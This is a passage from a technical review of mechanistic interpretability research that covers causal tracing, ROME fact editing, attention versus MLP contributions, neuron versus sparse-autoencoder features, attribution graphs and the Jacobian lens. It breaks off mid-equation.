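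Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) intervened directly in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, three times on each of about 1,000 facts. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("Space Needle"), which usually made the model lose the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the normal run. They measured the effect of that activation as

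$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Seattle})$$

This procedure, called causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that tests sufficiency. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, the most for any layer at that token. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs at that token, ten neighbouring layers at a time, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, in later layers.

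Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them at its last token. Their editing method, ROME, rewrites a fact there with a weight change of the same form as Astra's edit, $W \to W + v s^\top$. Let $n^*$ be the neuron activations at "Needle" and $u$ an output, found by gradient descent, that makes the model answer "Paris". ROME then sets

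$$v = u - W n^*, \qquad s = \frac{C^{-1} n^*}{n^{*\top} C^{-1} n^*}$$

where $C$ is the average of $n n^\top$ over ordinary text. Since $s \cdot n^* = 1$, the edited block outputs exactly $u$ at "Needle". The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps $s \cdot n$ small on ordinary text, so the edit does little elsewhere.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the intermediate steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They multiplied the residual stream at the subject's last token by the unembedding matrix and measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were related to the subject. Removing the outputs of early MLP blocks reduced that share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. The MLP blocks therefore add attributes of the building to the vector at "Needle".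 They can't select the relevant attribute yet, because "is in downtown" comes later in the prompt and information doesn't pass from later tokens to earlier ones.

Researchers tested how information moves from the subject to the last position by blocking attention between them in several neighbouring layers at once. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it in earlier layers, so information about which attribute is needed reaches the last position before the attribute itself. The attention output at the last position often already favoured the right answer, partly because some heads map subjects to attributes in their own weights, which means that facts are not stored only in the MLP blocks.

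Several components then raise the answer's score together. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found heads that promote many attributes of the subject whatever the prompt requires, and heads that promote many answers of the right type whatever the subject. For example, if the first group adds 2 to the logits of "Seattle" and "tower", and the second adds 2 to those of "Seattle" and "Chicago", then "Seattle" has the highest total, 4, even though each group raises another word by the same amount.

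### Why causal tracing is a poor guide to editing

If causal tracing finds where the model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took several hundred facts that GPT-J answered correctly and measured the tracing effect of each fact in each layer. They then edited the MLP weights at various layers using ROME, a related method called MEMIT that spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning restricted to the chosen layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved:

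$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{original}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(\text{new})}$$

The layer with the largest tracing effect differed widely between facts. For many facts it lay outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but editing inside that range still worked. Within a given layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the edit's success was close to zero and sometimes slightly negative. Some layers were good places to edit whichever fact was involved. The choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised that figure by only about 0.1 percentage points.

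One possible explanation was that writing a new fact is a different task from finding an old one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of edit, including erasing the fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the original answer even when noise corrupted the subject. The last closely resembles causal tracing and was the only one for which tracing helped noticeably. Even there, tracing explained only about 3 percentage points more of the variance, and the choice of layer remained a far better predictor.

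An edit can succeed in a different layer from the one where tracing locates a fact, because it can override the stored fact without changing it. Suppose that the MLP blocks in layers 5, 15 and 20 add 1, 4 and 1 towards "Seattle" at the position of "Needle". Tracing would identify layer 15. But an edit in layer 5 could add 10 towards "Paris", and heads in later layers would carry both to the end of the prompt, where "Paris" would win by 10 to 6, even though layer 15 would still add 4 towards "Seattle". Whether an edit works depends on whether later components can use what it adds, which may have little to do with where the original fact was stored.

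Causal tracing also measures activations, while editing changes weights. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 restores everything that earlier layers wrote into it, so the peak could mark where information has accumulated rather than the weights that supplied it. And because the noise hides the subject's identity, restoring an activation may help by giving later layers the information that the text is about the Space Needle, which they then use to retrieve the city.

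Meng and colleagues' edits did generalise best in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also highest on average. Hase and colleagues' result is compatible with that, since it concerns differences between individual facts. It also does not affect the evidence from blocked attention. But it undermines the practical case for tracing, because someone who wants to edit one fact learns almost nothing from tracing it first.

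### How much comes from MLP blocks and how much from attention

Recent measurements differ on whether attention heads or MLP layers matter more. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied grammar instead of facts. They had Llama 3 8B transform sentences in ten ways, such as turning "It seems that John is honest" into "John seems to be honest". They zeroed the output of one attention head or one whole MLP block at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct token fell. Summed over all layers, MLP blocks accounted for 65% of the effect and attention for 35%. Several heads contributed to each transformation, and none was a bottleneck.

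Chen and colleagues also report that the effect is concentrated late in the network, with 38% of the total in layers 24 to 32. The concentration is mild, since those layers make up more than a quarter of the model. When the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to earlier layers, the correct token had almost no probability before layer 20, but those layers may have prepared the answer in a form the matrix can't decode.

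Attention matters more when a stored fact conflicts with a false statement in the prompt. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024), a doctoral thesis, includes a study of such conflicts with Francesco Ortu and others. A typical prompt contains the false claim that Google developed the iPhone, followed by "iPhone was developed by" for the model to complete. In GPT-2, attention blocks contributed more than MLP blocks to the difference between the scores of "Google" and "Apple". When Ortu, Jin and colleagues strengthened a few heads' attention from the last position to "Google", the share of factual answers rose from about 4% to 50%. This happened because these heads lower the score of the word they attend to, not because they retrieve "Apple".

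Different tasks may well rely on different components, but the measured shares of attention and MLP layers also depend on how researchers measure them. Suppose that an MLP block adds 2 to the answer's logit, and that attention adds another 2 as long as at least one of two heads delivers the subject. Zeroing the block lowers the logit by 2, while zeroing either head alone changes nothing. Testing components one at a time therefore attributes the whole effect to the MLP block, even though zeroing both heads together would also lower the logit by 2. Now suppose that attention's contribution requires both heads, because one passes its result to the other. Zeroing either head now lowers the logit by 2, so the two effects sum to 4 and attention's share is two thirds, although attention still adds only 2 to the logit.

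Chen and colleagues' 65/35 split underestimates attention's contribution if heads can stand in for one another, because the study compared single heads with whole MLP blocks. It also measured probabilities, which respond unevenly to changes in the logits. If the correct token leads its only rival by 6 logits and two components supply 3 each, removing either one lowers the token's probability from 99.8% to 95.3%, while removing both lowers it to 50%. The two separate effects add up to about 9 percentage points, but the joint effect is almost 50.

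The result also depends on the kind of ablation. If an early MLP block writes a constant that later layers need for any text, zero ablation overstates the block's contribution to grammar because it removes that constant, whereas mean ablation preserves it.

### Heads that carry separable concepts

In Gemma 2 27B, a few heads represent one part of a problem separately from the rest. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) used prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the correct completion is "Ottawa". The model has to infer from the examples that the second item is the capital of the first city's country, which the prompt never names. Other prompts started from universities or landmarks, or required international calling codes instead of capitals. The prompts covered more than 40 countries.

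If a head represents only the country, its output should still be useful in a different kind of puzzle. In one test, the source prompt ended with EPFL, a Swiss university, and required a calling code, while the target prompt ended with Birmingham and required a capital. Patching a head that carries "Switzerland" from the source prompt into the target prompt should change the answer from "London" to "Bern". One pair of heads in layer 24 had an especially strong effect of this type. In one such experiment, with 20 example pairs in each prompt, patching both heads at the last token moved the expected new answer from a typical rank in the hundreds or thousands into the model's top ten at least 73% of the time. It became the top answer more than 40% of the time.

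This is strong evidence that the pair carries the country in a reusable form, although patching it failed to produce the intended answer in more than half of cases. Patching had little effect when the prompt contained only two examples, even though the pair's outputs already differed noticeably between countries. The information had therefore reached the last position, but later layers made little use of it.

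Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, responded to the type of answer. Their outputs were similar for all prompts that called for a capital, even when the answers in the examples were shuffled so that no rule linked the pairs. Gemma 2 2B, which is much smaller and was much less accurate, had only a weak and noisy version of the heads that carry information about the country.

MLP blocks had weaker effects than heads in these experiments, and the ones that mattered came after layer 24 and mostly distinguished the type of answer. This looks like the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found, but the patches changed activations only at the last token. If recall works as it does in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, MLP blocks do much of their processing at the "Oshawa" token, and heads then move the result to the last token. Patching only at the last token would then count the MLP blocks' earlier contribution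 as part of the heads' effect.

### Shared heads and relation-specific heads

A model could have separate attention heads for each relation it has learned, such as country-to-capital. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) examines this for heads that copy misleading words from the prompt. For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". Niu and colleagues had earlier found heads whose removal reduces this tendency, called contextual entrainment, and described them as largely specific to one task or relation.

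Zheng and Shi searched Llama 3.1 8B for such heads using 19 relations from four families, including part and whole (wheel and car) and category membership (sparrow and bird). They used gradient descent to learn which heads to remove, then zeroed the top 80. They measured recovery on the same scale as for activation patching, with $M$ as the logit of the correct answer minus that of the distractor. A recovery of 1 means that zeroing the heads exactly offset the harm done by the distractor.

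| Source of the 80 heads | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Search over all relations together | 1.464 |
| Search on the tested relation alone | 1.404 |
| Search on the relation's family | 1.306 |
| Search on the family, excluding the heads from the first row | 0.959 |

Random sets of heads had almost no effect or made the results worse. The separate searches often found the same heads. A set found on one relation shared about 33 of its 80 heads with the set found on all relations, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Heads that the searches rarely found had almost no effect, with a recovery of 0.082.

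Zheng and Shi therefore divide the heads for each relation into a shared core, heads specific to the relation's family, and heads specific to the relation itself. In a regression on the change in $M$, removing the core contributed 2.9 logits, removing the family-specific heads 1.0, and removing the relation-specific heads 1.2. Adding interaction terms between the groups barely improved the fit. The core is also a more selective target for intervention, because removing it barely affected the model's ordinary completion of facts, while removing the sets found on single relations impaired it more.

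Still, "core" may suggest too sharp a boundary. The last row of the table shows that ablating 80 heads from outside the shared set can offset almost all of the harm, so plenty of copying must happen outside that set. A recovery above 1 also means the ablated model favoured the correct answer by more than it did without any distractor, so the ablation did more than undo the copying. Since these heads copy from the prompt, heads that recall stored facts may be organised differently.

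The effects of individual heads are not additive either. Recovery was 0.207 for the top 20 heads from the search over all relations, 0.724 for the top 40 and 1.464 for all 80. If the effects were additive and the ranking put the strongest heads first, the top 20 would account for at least a quarter of the total, or about 0.37. Some heads seem to matter only once others are removed, and a later section covers how models compensate in this way.

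Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured such interactions directly in GPT-2 small. They intervened on two attention heads together, using sentences that test for gender bias, and subtracted the effects of intervening on each head alone:

$$E(A, B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

For many pairs of components, the combined effect differed from the sum of the individual effects. Pairs of MLP layers also interacted on a second dataset. Choosing the components with the largest individual effects can therefore miss the most influential combination.

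Yan and colleagues instead search for influential sets of components using the same kind of soft patching as Arora and colleagues, adding a penalty that pushes each component's fraction towards 0 or 1. In GPT-2 medium, the resulting sets were more influential than the components with the largest individual effects. They were almost as influential as sets from a greedy search, which adds the best remaining component at each step, and were found 229 times faster.

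### How many neurons does it take to get a fact wrong?

Interactions are one reason removing a single component seldom changes a model's answer. Shone and Dunlap found something similar for neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026). Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. The significance of this result depends on how strictly one judges relatedness, since many concepts have some connection to Seattle, for example.

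The number of neurons that must be silenced to change a model's answer depends on the model's confidence as well as on how widely it distributes the fact. If 40 neurons each add 0.25 to the logit of "Seattle", and "Seattle" leads its closest rival by 4, then silencing 16 of them only produces a tie, and silencing any 17 changes the answer. If the lead were only 1, silencing five would be enough, although the fact would still be spread over the same 40 neurons.

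Neurons contribute to more than one fact, which is a problem for anyone who wants to change only one. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron helps produce the name, seemingly regardless of which fact is involved. Silencing it to weaken one of these facts would probably weaken the other.

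A wrong answer is also weak evidence that a model has lost the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Models trained with these methods did worse on the test, but their weights probably still stored many of the answers.

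## Single neurons or learned features as the unit to change

Researchers gave up on neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly because changing one neuron can affect unrelated facts. An example is the neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author. But this neuron is also easy to describe, since it adds the same name in both cases. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. The dispute matters for intervention because neurons are part of the model, whereas the features an SAE learns belong to a second network that only approximates the model.

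### The case against neurons

Shone and Dunlap trace the shift to learned features to three observations, each of which would make intervention harder. First, a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, and changing such a neuron changes unrelated behaviour. Second, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer. If it does, knowing what a vector does in layer 10 reveals little about its effect in layer 20. Third, computations such as recalling a fact seem to involve many neurons. If hundreds of neurons contribute to a fact, changing one of them achieves almost nothing.

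In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls how uninterpretable neurons looked in 2023. In a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers mostly blamed superposition and concluded that they had to untangle the neurons with a tool such as an SAE before they could study them.

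However, a neuron can respond to several concepts without any superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an informal research note, gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the concepts lie at right angles to each other but are not aligned with individual neurons. Concept A might set two neurons to $(1, 1)$ and concept B might set them to $(1, -1)$. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, and silencing either neuron halves the measured strength of whichever concept is present. Evidence against superposition is therefore not enough to justify intervening on single neurons, because one also has to show that concepts line up with them.

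Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a model at or near full capacity to compress concepts in the residual stream but not in its neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the stream needs the compression far more. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. All of these roughly 459,000 neurons write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles. Even if every neuron stood for one concept, adding more of one neuron's vector would still change the readings along many others.

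### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$n = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first reading works as a gate. With a gate reading of 4 and a second reading of 2, the activation is about 7.9. If the second reading is −2, the activation is about −7.9. If the gate reading is −4, the activation stays within 0.15 of zero either way. A neuron can therefore add its output vector $w$ or the exact opposite, and researchers call these its two poles. The "John" neuron adds the name through its negative pole, so clamping it to a positive value would probably push the model away from "John".

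In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent disorder to neurons that start by detecting one pattern and extend to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

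The essay makes a similar argument about InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. After Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were interpretable. This suggests that the model's design, not a shortage of neurons, had made them hard to interpret, although an image model is limited evidence about language models.

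Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide, because it depends on how weak an activation counts and what qualifies as a single function. An automated tool listed unrelated functions for a Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. Editing a neuron can still have side effects when one of its functions grew out of another. Weakening the "iy" neuron, for example, would also affect "do it yourself".

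*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. The team traced which earlier components made each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fire and which later components used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that dominated their causal effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic. Tigges and Cammarata both work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

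AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested how much a judge model could predict from it. The judge distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token in passages where it fires strongly. Replacing the silenced neuron's activations with these predictions undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

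Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds rather than what makes it fire. They interpreted output vectors with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which finds the direction for each vocabulary word that, on average, makes the model more likely to say it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. An earlier automated description of when the "John" neuron fires doesn't mention John, so descriptions based only on inputs may have made neurons' roles seem less clear than they are. But a single clear output doesn't make a neuron safe to change, because the model can use that output for different purposes, as it does with "John".

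### One vector at several layers

Shone and Dunlap tested whether layers represent concepts differently by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a researcher usually doesn't have to reinterpret it at each layer it reaches. This fits the structure of the residual stream, since a stable format lets every later layer use what an earlier one added.

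A researcher could take a vector from a neuron in one layer and try it in another, but the size of its effect may depend on the layer, as it does for contrastive steering vectors.

### How many neurons a behaviour needs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features as the parts of a circuit, a set of components that can produce a behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in which Llama 3.1 8B should, for example, prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by estimated effect, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. They scored each circuit by the logit difference between the right verb and the wrong one, scaled so that 0 is the model with every neuron ablated and 1 is the intact model. A circuit of about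 200 neurons scored close to 1, and ablating only those neurons removed almost all of the preference for the right verb. Circuits built from the features of SAEs trained on MLP outputs were no sparser than those built from neurons.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs. First, researchers had represented the neurons by the MLP block's output vector, whose coordinates have no special status. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, researchers had ranked components by integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the current input and needs only one backward pass. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too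 many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity across general text rather than on one task. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and a router chooses a few experts for each token. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and zeroed the other 92.2%. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

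If the loss were 2.00, this would raise it to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. But because the loss is an average, it would rise by the same amount if 99 tokens out of 100 were unaffected and the hundredth became about 330 times less likely. The rise can therefore be small even when something rare is seriously damaged.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the figure comes from one model and leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. Once the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every family of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

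| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

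These counts suggest that a large model's predictions will be hard to explain completely, neuron by neuron. They matter less for changing one behaviour, which may depend on a few hundred neurons even if the whole prediction needs hundreds of thousands. But Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons control a choice between two forms of a verb, and a broader behaviour could need many more.

### A neuron as a steering vector gated by context

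Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". An ordinary steering vector usually has the same strength at every position, whereas a neuron adds its vector $w$ with a strength $n$ that depends on the text. If a neuron has activations of 0, 0 and 6 on three tokens, doubling its activation adds another $6w$ at the third token and changes nothing at the others. A researcher could instead add $6w$ at all three tokens, regardless of context. A researcher could also keep the neuron's activations and change its vector. Replacing $w$ with $w + \beta v$ adds $6\beta v$ at the third token only, which is the simplest case of a weight edit that is equivalent to steering.

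In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues changed a single neuron in layer 23 whose automated description concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of the questions, this could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". That is a large effect for one neuron out of almost half a million. But the experiment tracked only the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city, so it doesn't show what else changed.

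Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained methods more broadly. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. The chosen neurons' output vectors steered open-weight models about as well as the trained methods did. This makes neurons a serious alternative to SAE features, which Jørgensen and Hansen found can also steer well when researchers choose them carefully.

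Neurons did less well as detectors. They generally recognised harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron's vector may therefore be more useful than its gate. To steer only in certain contexts, it might work better to add the neuron's vector whenever a trained classifier recognises the context.

### Changing one concept only

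Learned features and neurons may overlap more than the dispute suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. Many transcoder features were copies of single neurons, with matching input weights, output vectors and activations. Only these features reappeared when the researchers trained again from a different random start. The weights of the remaining features stayed close to their initial values, but those features represented many interpretable concepts that the neurons' output vectors did not capture.

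If a concept has its own neuron, training a transcoder to find it adds little. If it doesn't, a learned feature may be the only single unit to change, but it is less dependable than a neuron because training the transcoder again might produce a different feature. Learned features also score higher than neurons on automated interpretability tests, so a researcher searching by label may find a suitable feature more easily than a suitable neuron.

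Editing even a well-described neuron requires caution. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are most precise for the strongest activations. Changing a neuron only in one of those ranges would not affect its activations at the other extreme or the weak ones that nobody can describe well. It would also leave unchanged every other neuron that contributes to the concept. Silencing more of these neurons makes the intended change more complete but adds the side effects of each.

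The descriptions may also fail on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results came from, and suggests testing neurons on gibberish, new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, strings known to cause erratic behaviour, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Tigges and colleagues did go beyond existing text by having a model write passages using only a neuron's description, and these made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But the model wrote those passages to match the description, while a jailbreak could make the same neuron fire for a reason that the description leaves out.

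## Changing an intermediate step of the model's reasoning

A pathway intervention changes a concept that the model computes on the way to an answer, and tests whether later steps use the new concept. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the intermediate concept is Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the correct answer, "Austin". If a researcher replaces Texas with California inside the model and it answers "Sacramento", a later step has probably looked up the capital of whichever state it received. Raising the score of "Sacramento" directly would produce the same word without testing that step. When Arora and colleagues changed one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the answer to the Dallas question could change from "Austin" to "Texas", but that edit changed the kind of answer the model gave, not the intermediate concept.

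The model may have no intermediate step, since it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data. Path patching can test whether one component passes information to another, but researchers must first find where the model represents the intermediate step. Anthropic's researchers have published two methods for finding it, attribution graphs in 2025 and the Jacobian lens in 2026.

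### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on one prompt, with links showing how much each contributes to later features and to the answer. Links between SAE features are hard to calculate because they pass through MLP neurons, whose response to one feature depends on everything else in the residual stream. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a solution called the transcoder, which imitates a whole MLP block with only a few features active at a time, so its features can replace the neurons.

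Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{k}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ lists the feature values at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates that layer's MLP output. For a given prompt, they replace the MLP blocks with these features and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original model's run. They then add an "error node" for the difference between the MLP's actual output and $\hat{y}^\ell$. With all this fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of links, and the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the value of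 $s$ multiplied by a fixed weight.

Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for naming a capital, and −1 from error nodes. Its total input is 4. Without the Texas features, the total would be 1, which may be too little to activate the "Austin" feature.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their transcoder had 30 million features, and they grouped the important ones by hand. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that did not go through Texas, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

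A graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested its predictions on the real model. Clamping the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their usual value weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model produce words that were not capitals. To find features for California, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, which suggests that the later step responds more readily to a state than to another kind of place.

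A planned word can also be an intermediate step. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when Lindsey and colleagues intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

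### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even for those prompts, the published findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The Texas example is therefore good evidence that two-step recall happens in this model, but not that most of its answers can be traced this way.

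Some of the gap comes from the transcoder. In an 18-layer research model, replacing every MLP block with the largest transcoder preserved the top next token on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts whose next token the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which made the test harder than ordinary text. Error nodes make the substitute's output match the original model's exactly on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them, and the graph doesn't show what produced them. Even when the outputs match, the mechanisms may differ, so the two networks can respond differently once someone changes a feature.

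Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what a head carried from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". After pruning, the graph typically has a tenth of its original nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, so researchers simplify the diagrams by hand before publishing them.

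The interventions provide less independent confirmation of the graph than they might seem to, because the technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. This partly guarantees that the graph and the model agree before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the change to "Sacramento". According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have jointly replicated and extended work on attribution graphs.

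### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs require a transcoder with up to millions of features, and someone has to label the important ones. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) needs only one matrix per layer, and each of its directions is already labeled with a word. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

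A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, which records how much each number in one vector changes after a tiny change to each number in another. For layer $\ell$, the J-lens uses the average

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\; m \ge t}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial z_m}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $z_m$ is the stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. In practice, the default version stops one layer early, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

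Multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives $W_U J_\ell$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "spider" is its J-lens vector, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. To read an activation, one computes

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

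The averaging is needed because a model can use the same concept in different ways. In a question about legs, extra activation along a spider direction might mainly make the model say "eight", while in a story it might make the model say "web". Over many texts, these effects should largely average out, leaving the general tendency to say "spider".

An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to a middle layer, as if $J_\ell$ were the identity. It agrees closely with the J-lens in the last few layers. On six sets of prompts with a known but unstated intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens ranked the concept higher than the logit lens did on all six, although the advantage was modest on two. On two-step questions, projecting out the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output distribution about twice as much as projecting out the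 logit lens direction.

### Swapping one concept for another

To replace spider with ant, one first works out how much of each vector the activation contains, and then exchanges the two amounts. With $V = [v_{\text{spider}}\; v_{\text{ant}}]$, the steps are

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

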